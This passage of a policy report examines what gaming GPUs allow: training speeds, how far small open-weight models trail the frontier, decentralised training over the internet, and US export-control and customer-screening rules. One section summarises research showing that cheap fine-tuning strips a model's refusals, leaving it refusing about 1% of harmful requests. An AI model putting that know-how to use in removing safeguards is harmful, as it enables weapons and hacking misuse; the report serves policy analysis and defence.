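These projects suggest that 35% to 40% utilisation is a cautious assumption for a well-tuned job. *Asuka-FM* reached 51% on its RTX 4090, and *Puro-2B* reached about 73% on 24 cards. *Quartet II* reached 92% with a model small enough for one RTX 5090, processing 28,000 tokens a second with 16-bit numbers and 52,000 with 4-bit numbers. One card could then train the 1.1-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens in nine days with 16-bit numbers, or five with 4-bit numbers. But specialists carried out all three projects, and a beginner's first attempt may well fall below 35%.

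### What the capacity is worth

The best *Puro-2B* model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. Because anyone can download Qwen2.5-1.5B, spending $6,900 to train a similar model is a poor choice for someone who just wants a useful one. It is an achievement for a research group studying how pretraining works, because the group controls the data and can repeat the experiment.

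Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The eight-card machine would take 44 years to do that much computation. Meta used about 1.5 million times as much compute as the fine-tuning job described above.

Pretraining is more useful in fields where models are small and good open-weight ones don't exist. The revoked US threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological-sequence models is about 70 times what the eight-card machine does in a month. The best *Puro-2B* run used a sixth of the threshold. A well-equipped university group could reach it with gaming cards, but one person with a few of them would need years.

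### How far single-card models trail the frontier

For a developer who fine-tunes, the quality of the best open-weight model that fits on the card matters more than the card's training speed. Using data through August 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models able to run on one RTX 5090 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The company Artificial Analysis tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, level with OpenAI's then eight-month-old GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. The best closed models scored 57. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalises made-up ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored much lower than GPT-5 (−42 against −10). Small models have less room to store facts, and longer reasoning doesn't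 supply the missing ones.

In August the gap between small and much larger models seemed to have almost closed. Willison (2026) noted that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B takes up 17 GB, which leaves about 7 GB free on a 24 GB card.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index in October, with 60% of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best open-weight model of any size and the best closed one widened from 3 points to 12. On the new index, the small model scores 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*) and the leader, from Anthropic, scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

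Part of the fall may come from developers tuning their models to public tests, which is easier than improving them in general. But the new index also includes different and harder work, such as long coding and research tasks, and small models may be worse at it. The two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and converting the scores into months would require scores for older models on the new index.

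*How far behind are open models?* compares public with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Applying this rough correction to April's eight-month lag gives about 16 months. GPT-5 at its medium setting was also slightly below the frontier of its day, which would make the lag a little longer. For late 2026, a reasonable working estimate is that models that run on one gaming card lag the frontier by eight to 18 months.

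Larger open-weight models are closer to the closed frontier than those that fit on a single card. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Being limited to a single card therefore puts the developer perhaps five to fourteen months further behind.

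A developer can save much of that time by renting. Eight H100s cost about $22 an hour at October's price, and their 640 GB of memory can hold a 753-billion-parameter model in 4 bits. If QLoRA's memory needs grow in proportion to model size, they could also fine-tune it. Software improvements also keep increasing what one card can do. Bartlett ran a 74-billion-parameter Nvidia model on a used RTX 3090 at about 90 tokens a second, with 128,000 tokens of context.

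### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one GPU for less than $200. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests, and its general abilities were largely intact. Qi and colleagues found in the same year that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals somewhat, so a developer may weaken them by accident.

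These models are old, but the cause of the weakness remains. Companies train models to refuse late in the training process, using comparatively little compute, and someone who has the parameters can change that behavior in the same way. A company that offers fine-tuning as an online service can inspect the customer's data and test the result. No outside company can do that when the model runs on the developer's own card.

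A model that no longer refuses may still be unable to help. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "high" risk level in both fields. It added little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but it also had far more compute and expertise than a small developer would.

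A model's pretraining data may matter more than the refusals added later. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model then resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. By the formula above, that much training would take an RTX 4090 only about 60 hours, so the protection didn't depend on a shortage of compute. The protection was incomplete because the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

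Small models also store fewer facts. A developer limited to one card has to start from a small model, and an adapter is a poor way to add a lot of knowledge. This is somewhat reassuring about biology, where obscure facts matter, but less so about hacking, where a model can try things and use the results to correct its mistakes.

The OpenAI result also describes a model from 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. At that pace, a reassuring test of what fine-tuned models can do would need repeating at least twice a year.

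## Can scattered machines be pooled to train a large model?

Yes, but the models trained this way so far are well behind the frontier, and the largest ones didn't use gaming cards. In March 2026 the company Covenant AI reported a 72-billion-parameter model that at least 70 participants had trained over the internet, each with eight or more of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. The largest run built mainly on gaming cards produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model with about a fifteenth as much compute. That run took 40 days, and a developer who could find 64 H100s to rent would have finished the same training in two weeks.

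### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training on several GPUs, each GPU holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the text. The GPUs average their corrections at every step so the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained on three continents in roughly 93,000 steps. At 32 bits each, one step's corrections to the ten billion parameters take up 40 GB, and the usual way of averaging them makes each machine send about twice that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed,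 sending 80 GB would take about three hours, and sending it at every step would take more than 30 years.

Home machines are also unreliable. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out that in ordinary training every machine waits for the slowest one. If a machine drops out, the whole job stops, and the developer has to restart it from the last saved copy.

### Training alone, then averaging

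Low-communication training lets each site train alone for many steps before exchanging anything with the others. The basic form is local SGD, named for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. The best-known version for language models is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

Every site starts a round with the same parameters and trains its copy for a set number of steps on its own text. It then works out its change, meaning its new parameters minus the ones it started with. The sites average their changes and update the shared model:

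new parameters = old parameters + α × average change

With α = 1, the result is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. All sites then start the next round from the new parameters.

INTELLECT-1's sites trained separately for 100 steps at a time and sent their changes as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, so they sent 400 times less data than in ordinary training. Over the home connection above, that would cut 30 years of sending to about a month. INTELLECT-1's links were much faster, at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits a second. The sites trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised, which typically took under two minutes within the United States and nearly eight across the world.

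*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Covenant AI compressed the changes much further. Each participant divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The participant kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so a small but persistent change was eventually sent.

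Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because each participant's compressed changes came to about 2 GB, and downloading those of 19 others at that speed would take about ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each GPU rather than each participant. Someone with a single home connection would probably wait longer than 70 seconds.

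Models trained separately at different sites also diverge, and averaging them gives a somewhat worse model than ordinary training would. Douillard and colleagues found that even 500 steps of separate training did little harm, but the harm grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same quality, though nobody has tried it. Researchers are still improving the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), for example, presents a version designed to keep training when some of the hardware fails.

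### Why memory still limits the model

In DiLoCo and similar methods, every site has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the rule from the previous section, training 72 billion parameters takes about 1,150 GB of memory. Eight B200s together have 1,440 GB, which explains Covenant AI's entry requirement. Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the rental cost of such a machine at about $50 an hour, so few people could afford to join a run that was formally open to everyone.

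When each participant's machine holds a full copy of the model, adding participants speeds up training but doesn't make room for a larger model. A thousand RTX 4090s used this way could train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the same as one RTX 4090, unless their owners moved some of the data into ordinary memory.

The alternative is to split the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. This removes the memory limit but creates far more traffic. Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in which the uncompressed results for one 4,096-token text would come to 84 MB at each handover. Sending them at 200 megabits a second would take over three seconds, and the run needed more than a billion handovers. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that a machine could rebuild the 5,120 numbers for each token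 exactly from about 51, which cut the sending time to about 0.03 seconds.

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently, with each site training only some of the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model. Experts are parts of the model, and only some of them process each token. The paper reports training a two-billion-parameter model this way on 16 separate data-centre cards with 48 GB of memory each.

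### Runs on data-centre accelerators

INTELLECT-1 was trained on one trillion tokens in 42 days, using H100s from 30 providers, with at most 112 running at once. When four of its twelve machines, each with eight GPUs, dropped out together, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy. The model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Two of Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with seven billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1 was therefore roughly as good as its size and training data would suggest, at least by the standards of early 2023.

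Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, with an average of 17 participants contributing to each round. The organisers used software to test whether each participant's changes improved the model's predictions on sample text, rather than selecting participants in advance. A blockchain called Bittensor handled the rewards.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. The comparison shows that training over the internet didn't ruin Covenant AI's model, but it can't show how much quality was lost, because training data improved between 2023 and 2026. Consilience, an earlier internet-trained model with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

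Orion-100B has more parameters but was barely trained. Its developer, Macrocosmos, split 100 billion parameters across single A100s in five American data centres and trained the model for about two days on 1.1 billion tokens. A model that size should be trained on about two trillion tokens, which would take seven years at the speed Cruz reports. The run was a test of the system, which trained about 65% as fast as the same GPUs would have in one place.

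None of these runs involved a gaming card, so they say little about what owners of home PCs could do together.

### Runs on gaming cards

Pluralis' first public run, Node0-7.5B, came closest to the popular idea of pooled home computers. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer GPUs over three weeks in 2025. Many participants had connections slower than 100 megabits a second. The model trained on 36 billion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Eight RTX 4090s in one room could do nearly as much computation in a month.

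The next run, Pluralis-8B, did 19 times as much between May and June 2026. Contributors needed a 200-megabit connection and a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory. Of the 330 contributed machines, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and the rest had professional cards such as Nvidia's L40S.

Many of those gaming cards probably weren't in gaming PCs. The median machine had 504 GB of system memory, many times what a gamer would buy, and memory size had little to do with GPU type. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says its runs combine home GPUs with cloud machines and machines from small operators on rental marketplaces. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own, which did all the work on the first and last parts of the model. At most about 60 contributors worked on the middle at any time.

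Training speed stayed fairly steady even though contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same theoretical computing power, the pool processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. Pluralis admitted only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, mostly because the run was full.

Even so, Luo and colleagues did more than half as much computation on RTX 5090s in 17 days, without pooling anything over the internet.

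| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Same compute on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | $115,000 |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Gaming and other consumer cards | $3,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at once, each with at least eight B200s | $910,000 |
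| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Mostly gaming cards, plus professional cards | $59,000 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s | $1,300 |

The last column assumes 40% utilisation and October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour. It suggests that saving money isn't yet a strong reason to pool gaming cards, since many start-ups could afford $59,000. Pooling makes more sense when contributors are unpaid or receive a share in the model, or when no H100s are available to rent.

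### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does, because each machine can generate attempts at a task on its own, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained this way with an open group of contributors. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training, according to Epoch AI.

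The model needs 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, too much for one gaming card. It is unclear how much the training helped. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the scattered hardware may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

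### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time had used. Covenant-72B falls within that range. If the largest models had used about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, Pluralis-8B used about 20,000 times less. Both gaps have probably grown since, because frontier training compute had been growing fivefold each year.

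Training runs over the internet had been growing even faster, at about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because someone would have to supply enough machines.

Epoch AI's lower reference point is Folding@home, whose volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers. At its peak, the network could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold but only enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Training is also harder to divide among volunteers than protein simulation. The higher reference point is Bitcoin, whose mining equipment and sites cost about $30 billion. The same amount spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that networks of computers connected over the internet could grow 30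 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

The 2026 runs support that caution. Pluralis-8B, Orion-100B and Pluralis-13B all used less compute than Covenant-72B. Pluralis-13B was a September test on 62 billion tokens.

For gaming cards, recruiting enough machines is a bigger obstacle than supply. A network as efficient as Pluralis-8B's would need about 34,000 machines running at once to reach 10^25 FLOP in 40 days. That is less than 0.2% of the world's gaming cards with at least 16 GB, but over 300 times as many as Pluralis coordinated.

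### One owner or many volunteers

The same methods help large companies that can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates this with a ten-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed training", meaning that one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. They reserve "decentralised training" for runs in which a community supplies the computing power and no central organisation coordinates it. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) similarly distinguishes organisational from community-driven training, but many writers use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably.

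Oversight of distributed training depends on whether anyone is in charge of it. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to strengthen the leading companies by freeing them from local power limits, in which case a regulator would still know whom to hold responsible. A fully decentralised run might have no responsible organisation and nobody able to switch the model off. Decentralised training could also spread capable models more widely, especially if the companies that now publish open-weight models stopped doing so.

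Both kinds of training could also weaken compute thresholds, because a developer could split one job among several cloud companies, none of which would see its full size. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* made this argument in 2024 about proposals that tied customer screening to a threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calculates that small clusters could together exceed current thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. Kryś and colleagues want faster work on screening customers and monitoring what they run. They also expect total compute to remain important, since low-communication methods don't reduce how much a model needs.

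Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. Cheap models with many owners could counter the concentration of power in a few companies. People could train a model on private data, such as conversations or car records, without handing the data over, and the resulting model might suit local needs better. Countries could cooperate without sending data across borders. The researchers don't say whether decentralisation is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised training stays far behind the frontier and society can develop adequate defences.

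No run has yet been fully decentralised by their definition. Pluralis runs a service that must approve each machine before it can join. The service checks the hardware and software and requires the contributor to authenticate, and it can exclude a contributor by refusing to renew a short-lived credential. These checks protect the training from faulty or hostile machines, but Pluralis could add an identity check at the same point. Covenant AI would find this harder because it can count its participants only by their blockchain identifiers. Those can change hands, so it doesn't know exactly how many people took part.

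## What does the law already require of chip sellers and rental firms?

A US shop, broker or rental marketplace has no general duty to identify a customer who wants a few GPUs for use in the United States, or to ask what the GPUs are for. Legal duties apply when a chip crosses a border, when a data centre abroad provides a lot of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, or when the customer is under sanctions. A 2024 proposal to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers is not in force.

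Most of the relevant rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also apply to chips made abroad with US technology, including Nvidia's. A sale between two people in the United States is not an export, but the seller can still break the law by selling a chip they know the buyer will ship abroad illegally.

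### Which cards need a licence

The regulations put advanced AI chips in a category called 3A090, which includes any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its market. A data-centre chip with a lower TPP also qualifies if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is high enough. A density of at least 3.2 is enough for a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, and at least 1.6 is enough if the TPP is 2,400 or more.

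Gaming cards are exempt from the density test. The RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,100 and a chip area of 379 square millimetres, so its density is about 8.2. A data-centre chip with the same figures would fall under the strictest controls, but the 4080 doesn't because Nvidia designed and marketed it for gamers. The exemption still applies if a buyer installs a hundred of them in a data centre.

The table applies these tests to chips that a small developer might own and later sell. The TPP figures are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

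| Chip | Market | TPP | Needed under 3A090 to ship one to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Data centres | 2,000 | Nothing |
| RTX 4080 | Gaming | 3,100 | Nothing |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | 4,707 | Nothing |
| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | Licence or exception |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | Licence or exception |
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | Licence |

The V100 doesn't need a licence under these rules because it is an old design, with a chip so large for its performance that its performance density is only about 2.5. The A100 is just over the threshold, and a used one still needs a licence because the regulations make no allowance for age or wear. Other rules can block a shipment of any of these chips, for instance if the buyer is on a US blacklist.

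The exception for the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 is called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) created it along with the current thresholds. An exporter who wants to send one of these cards to China notifies the Bureau in advance, and the Bureau either lets the shipment go ahead or requires a full licence application. The Bureau later split off a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, for shipments that need no notification.

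The effect of the November 2026 rule on NAC is less clear. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan to ration advanced chips worldwide, had revised both exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions. NAC is older than the Diffusion Rule, so it probably survives in roughly its earlier form. An exporter would have to check the current wording of section 740.8 before relying on NAC.

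### What a seller has to know about the buyer

A licence requirement based on destination applies regardless of what the seller knows. Someone who posts an A100 to Shanghai without a licence breaks the rules even if the buyer is a harmless student. Other prohibitions apply only if the seller has "knowledge", for example that a domestic buyer will re-export the chip or that a foreign buyer will use it in a weapons programme.

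Under the regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A broker who avoids asking where 200 H100s are going, for fear of the answer, may therefore count as knowing their destination.

The Bureau publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", several of which fit the GPU trade well: the buyer won't say what the product is for, offers cash for something companies normally finance, turns down installation and maintenance, or gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. The 2023 rule added five more red flags. A seller who notices a red flag has to resolve it before going ahead. Otherwise, the Bureau's guidance doesn't require the seller to investigate what the buyer says, unless a specific rule requires it. This is much weaker than a bank's KYC duty,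 because the seller has to respond to suspicious facts but doesn't have to verify every customer's identity.

These rules bind private individuals as well as companies. Someone who sells an RTX 4090 to a neighbour isn't exporting it and needn't ask questions. If the neighbour mentions that the card is for a cousin in Beijing, the seller knows that an export is likely and has to take the licence requirement seriously. Someone who posts the card to Beijing themselves is the exporter and has the same duties as a distributor.

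Few private sellers are likely to know this. When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on its first chip rules, one commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them, and that small firms would either not know whether they were complying or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the thresholds. They are now easy to check against a datasheet, but an eBay seller would first have to know that the rule exists.

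Exporters also need to check buyers against the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US goods. For now, this mostly means searching the list for the buyer's name. A broader rule would extend the restrictions to firms owned 50% or more by listed parties, according to the National Law Review. The Bureau has suspended that rule through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). If the suspension ends, a small broker will have to trace who owns its customers, which is considerably harder.

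Used Chinese accelerators carry a different risk. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could itself violate US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A developer offered a cheap Ascend server would therefore need to check where the chips came from, which isn't necessary for an ordinary gaming card.

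### Customer screening as a condition of a licence

In January 2026 the US government began to require some foreign recipients of chips to screen their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review of applications to export H200-class chips to China and Macau. Officials used to presume refusal, but they now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

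One condition is that the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must get a description of those procedures and send it to the Bureau. It must also list any intended remote users that are located, or have a parent company, in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its rental customers will pass trained model weights to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission.

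This requirement does screen renters, and it works because the recipient can't legally get the chips otherwise. But the rule doesn't specify which documents the recipient must examine or how often it must repeat the check. The Bureau promises to confirm the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate, but doing so may be difficult inside a Chinese data centre.

The rule is plainly meant for large exporters. The exporter must report how many units of the product it has shipped in the United States, and the total processing performance sent to China can't exceed half of the amount shipped to US customers. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every shipment. The Bureau expected about 100 additional applications a year. A dealer with one used H200 could hardly supply sales figures for the whole product line, and a dealer in Germany couldn't use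 this route at all, because re-exports still face a presumption of refusal.

The licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other US arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). Industry had been unsure whether this requirement still applied after the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A dealer shipping H100s to a company in Singapore therefore has to find out who owns that company.

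The guidance doesn't require genuine operators of existing data centres to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips if they otherwise follow the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. This applies until the Bureau gives further notice.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could usually rent them, receiving the results of calculations while the chips stayed where they were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

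The new rule narrows this freedom by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre. Under section 744.24, created by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5". Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which has more than 20 members, including China, Russia and Iran.

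The rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, even if the data centre is in Norway or Japan. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries, which does not match the rule's text.

The rule probably doesn't cover a US marketplace that uses only machines in the United States, even when it rents to a Chinese company. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and delivering a chip from a US dealer to a US data centre is none of these. The case is not clear-cut because the Bureau's summary refers to "overseas" data centres, while its explanation of section 744.24 includes data centres "wherever located".

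### How much computing power triggers the rule

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which takes 758 H100s or 2,271 RTX 4090s. Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 probably don't count, because the rule covers only chips in the controlled categories.

| GPUs serving the listed companies | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 0.04% |
| 1 H100 | 15,832 | 0.13% |
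| 8 H100s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | Just over 100% |
| The 9,600 A100s listed on eBay in October | 47,923,200 | 399% |

The abandoned Diffusion Rule set a middle-tier country's quota at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The new threshold is about a sixty-sixth of that, but it is still far above what a small developer uses, and a company can do serious pretraining without triggering the rule. Renting 757 H100s, just under the limit, for a month would cost about $1.5 million at October's transaction price. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP that month, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B. In 13 months, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

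The threshold also applies to the total across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A neocloud with three connected sites would have to count all three toward the threshold.

The hosts on a rental marketplace are harder to classify. Each machine on Vast normally runs its own renter's job without sharing work with the others, so Vast's hosts probably aren't linked in this sense. An average Vast host has about 49 GPUs. Even if all of them were H100s rented to Chinese companies, they would reach only 6.5% of the threshold of 758 H100s. If regulators treated a whole marketplace as one linked data centre, it could reach the threshold much more easily, because 758 H100s are only about 3% of the estimated capacity of all the marketplaces combined.

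### What happens after the first sale

The control still applies when the chips are resold or their use changes. If a data centre in Norway buys 1,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents them all to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, even though the original sale was lawful. The same applies to someone who bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. Building a US chip into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the control, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content doesn't apply.

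Data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, so a data centre using this exemption has to find out both who its customer is and what the customer is doing.

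The Bureau expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. For a company near the threshold, this means screening customers, because it can't add up the computing power it provides to Chinese-owned customers without knowing who they are. A host with a few spare machines can be sure of staying under the threshold without identifying its customers.

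A separate part of the rule could affect small sellers much more. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for chips to be diverted. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter, or whoever makes the transfer, meets reporting conditions. The requirement has no 12-million threshold, so it applies even to a single A100, and it also covers transfers within those countries. Read literally, it requires a US licence for a private sale of a used A100 between two people in São Paulo, though US officials are unlikely to learn of such a sale.

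### Objections to the rule

The Bureau calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, but the law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". Operators could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they rented GPUs to Chinese companies, but they now have reason to worry that the government thinks some of those deals were illegal all along.

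The firm also calls the threshold and the way operators must add up their sites key issues for industry to comment on. An operator might respond by physically separating the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. That would make its total easier to calculate but its data centres less flexible.

The process has drawn criticism too. The government put the rule into effect before taking comments, which Johnson notes is often reserved for emergencies. The Bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau hadn't written. This process may help explain why the text leaves operators with basic questions. The public can comment until 19 January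 2027, so the details may still change.

### Sanctions and cash

Sanctions law covers much smaller transactions than the chip rules do. US persons (US citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the United States) may not deal with people or organisations on the Treasury's blocked list, or with companies at least 50% owned by blocked parties. They also need authorisation for most business with Iran, Cuba and North Korea. The law sets no minimum transaction size, so renting out a single GPU for an hour can be a violation.

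The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on a seller who didn't know who the customer was. No general rule requires a GPU marketplace to inspect identity documents, but this liability gives it a good reason to compare names with the blocked list and refuse connections from embargoed countries. Such checks catch people who give their real names and locations but are much less effective against anyone who lies.

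A US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash, for example for a used server, must report the payer's name, address and taxpayer number to the tax authorities within 15 days. Ordinary card payments and bank transfers don't trigger this report, so the rule applies to few GPU sales.

### Europe, Britain and China

China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires companies that provide cloud services, server hosting or rented server space to obtain a customer's real identity before the service begins. This includes companies that rent out GPUs as a cloud service, even though the law is aimed at fraud rather than AI.

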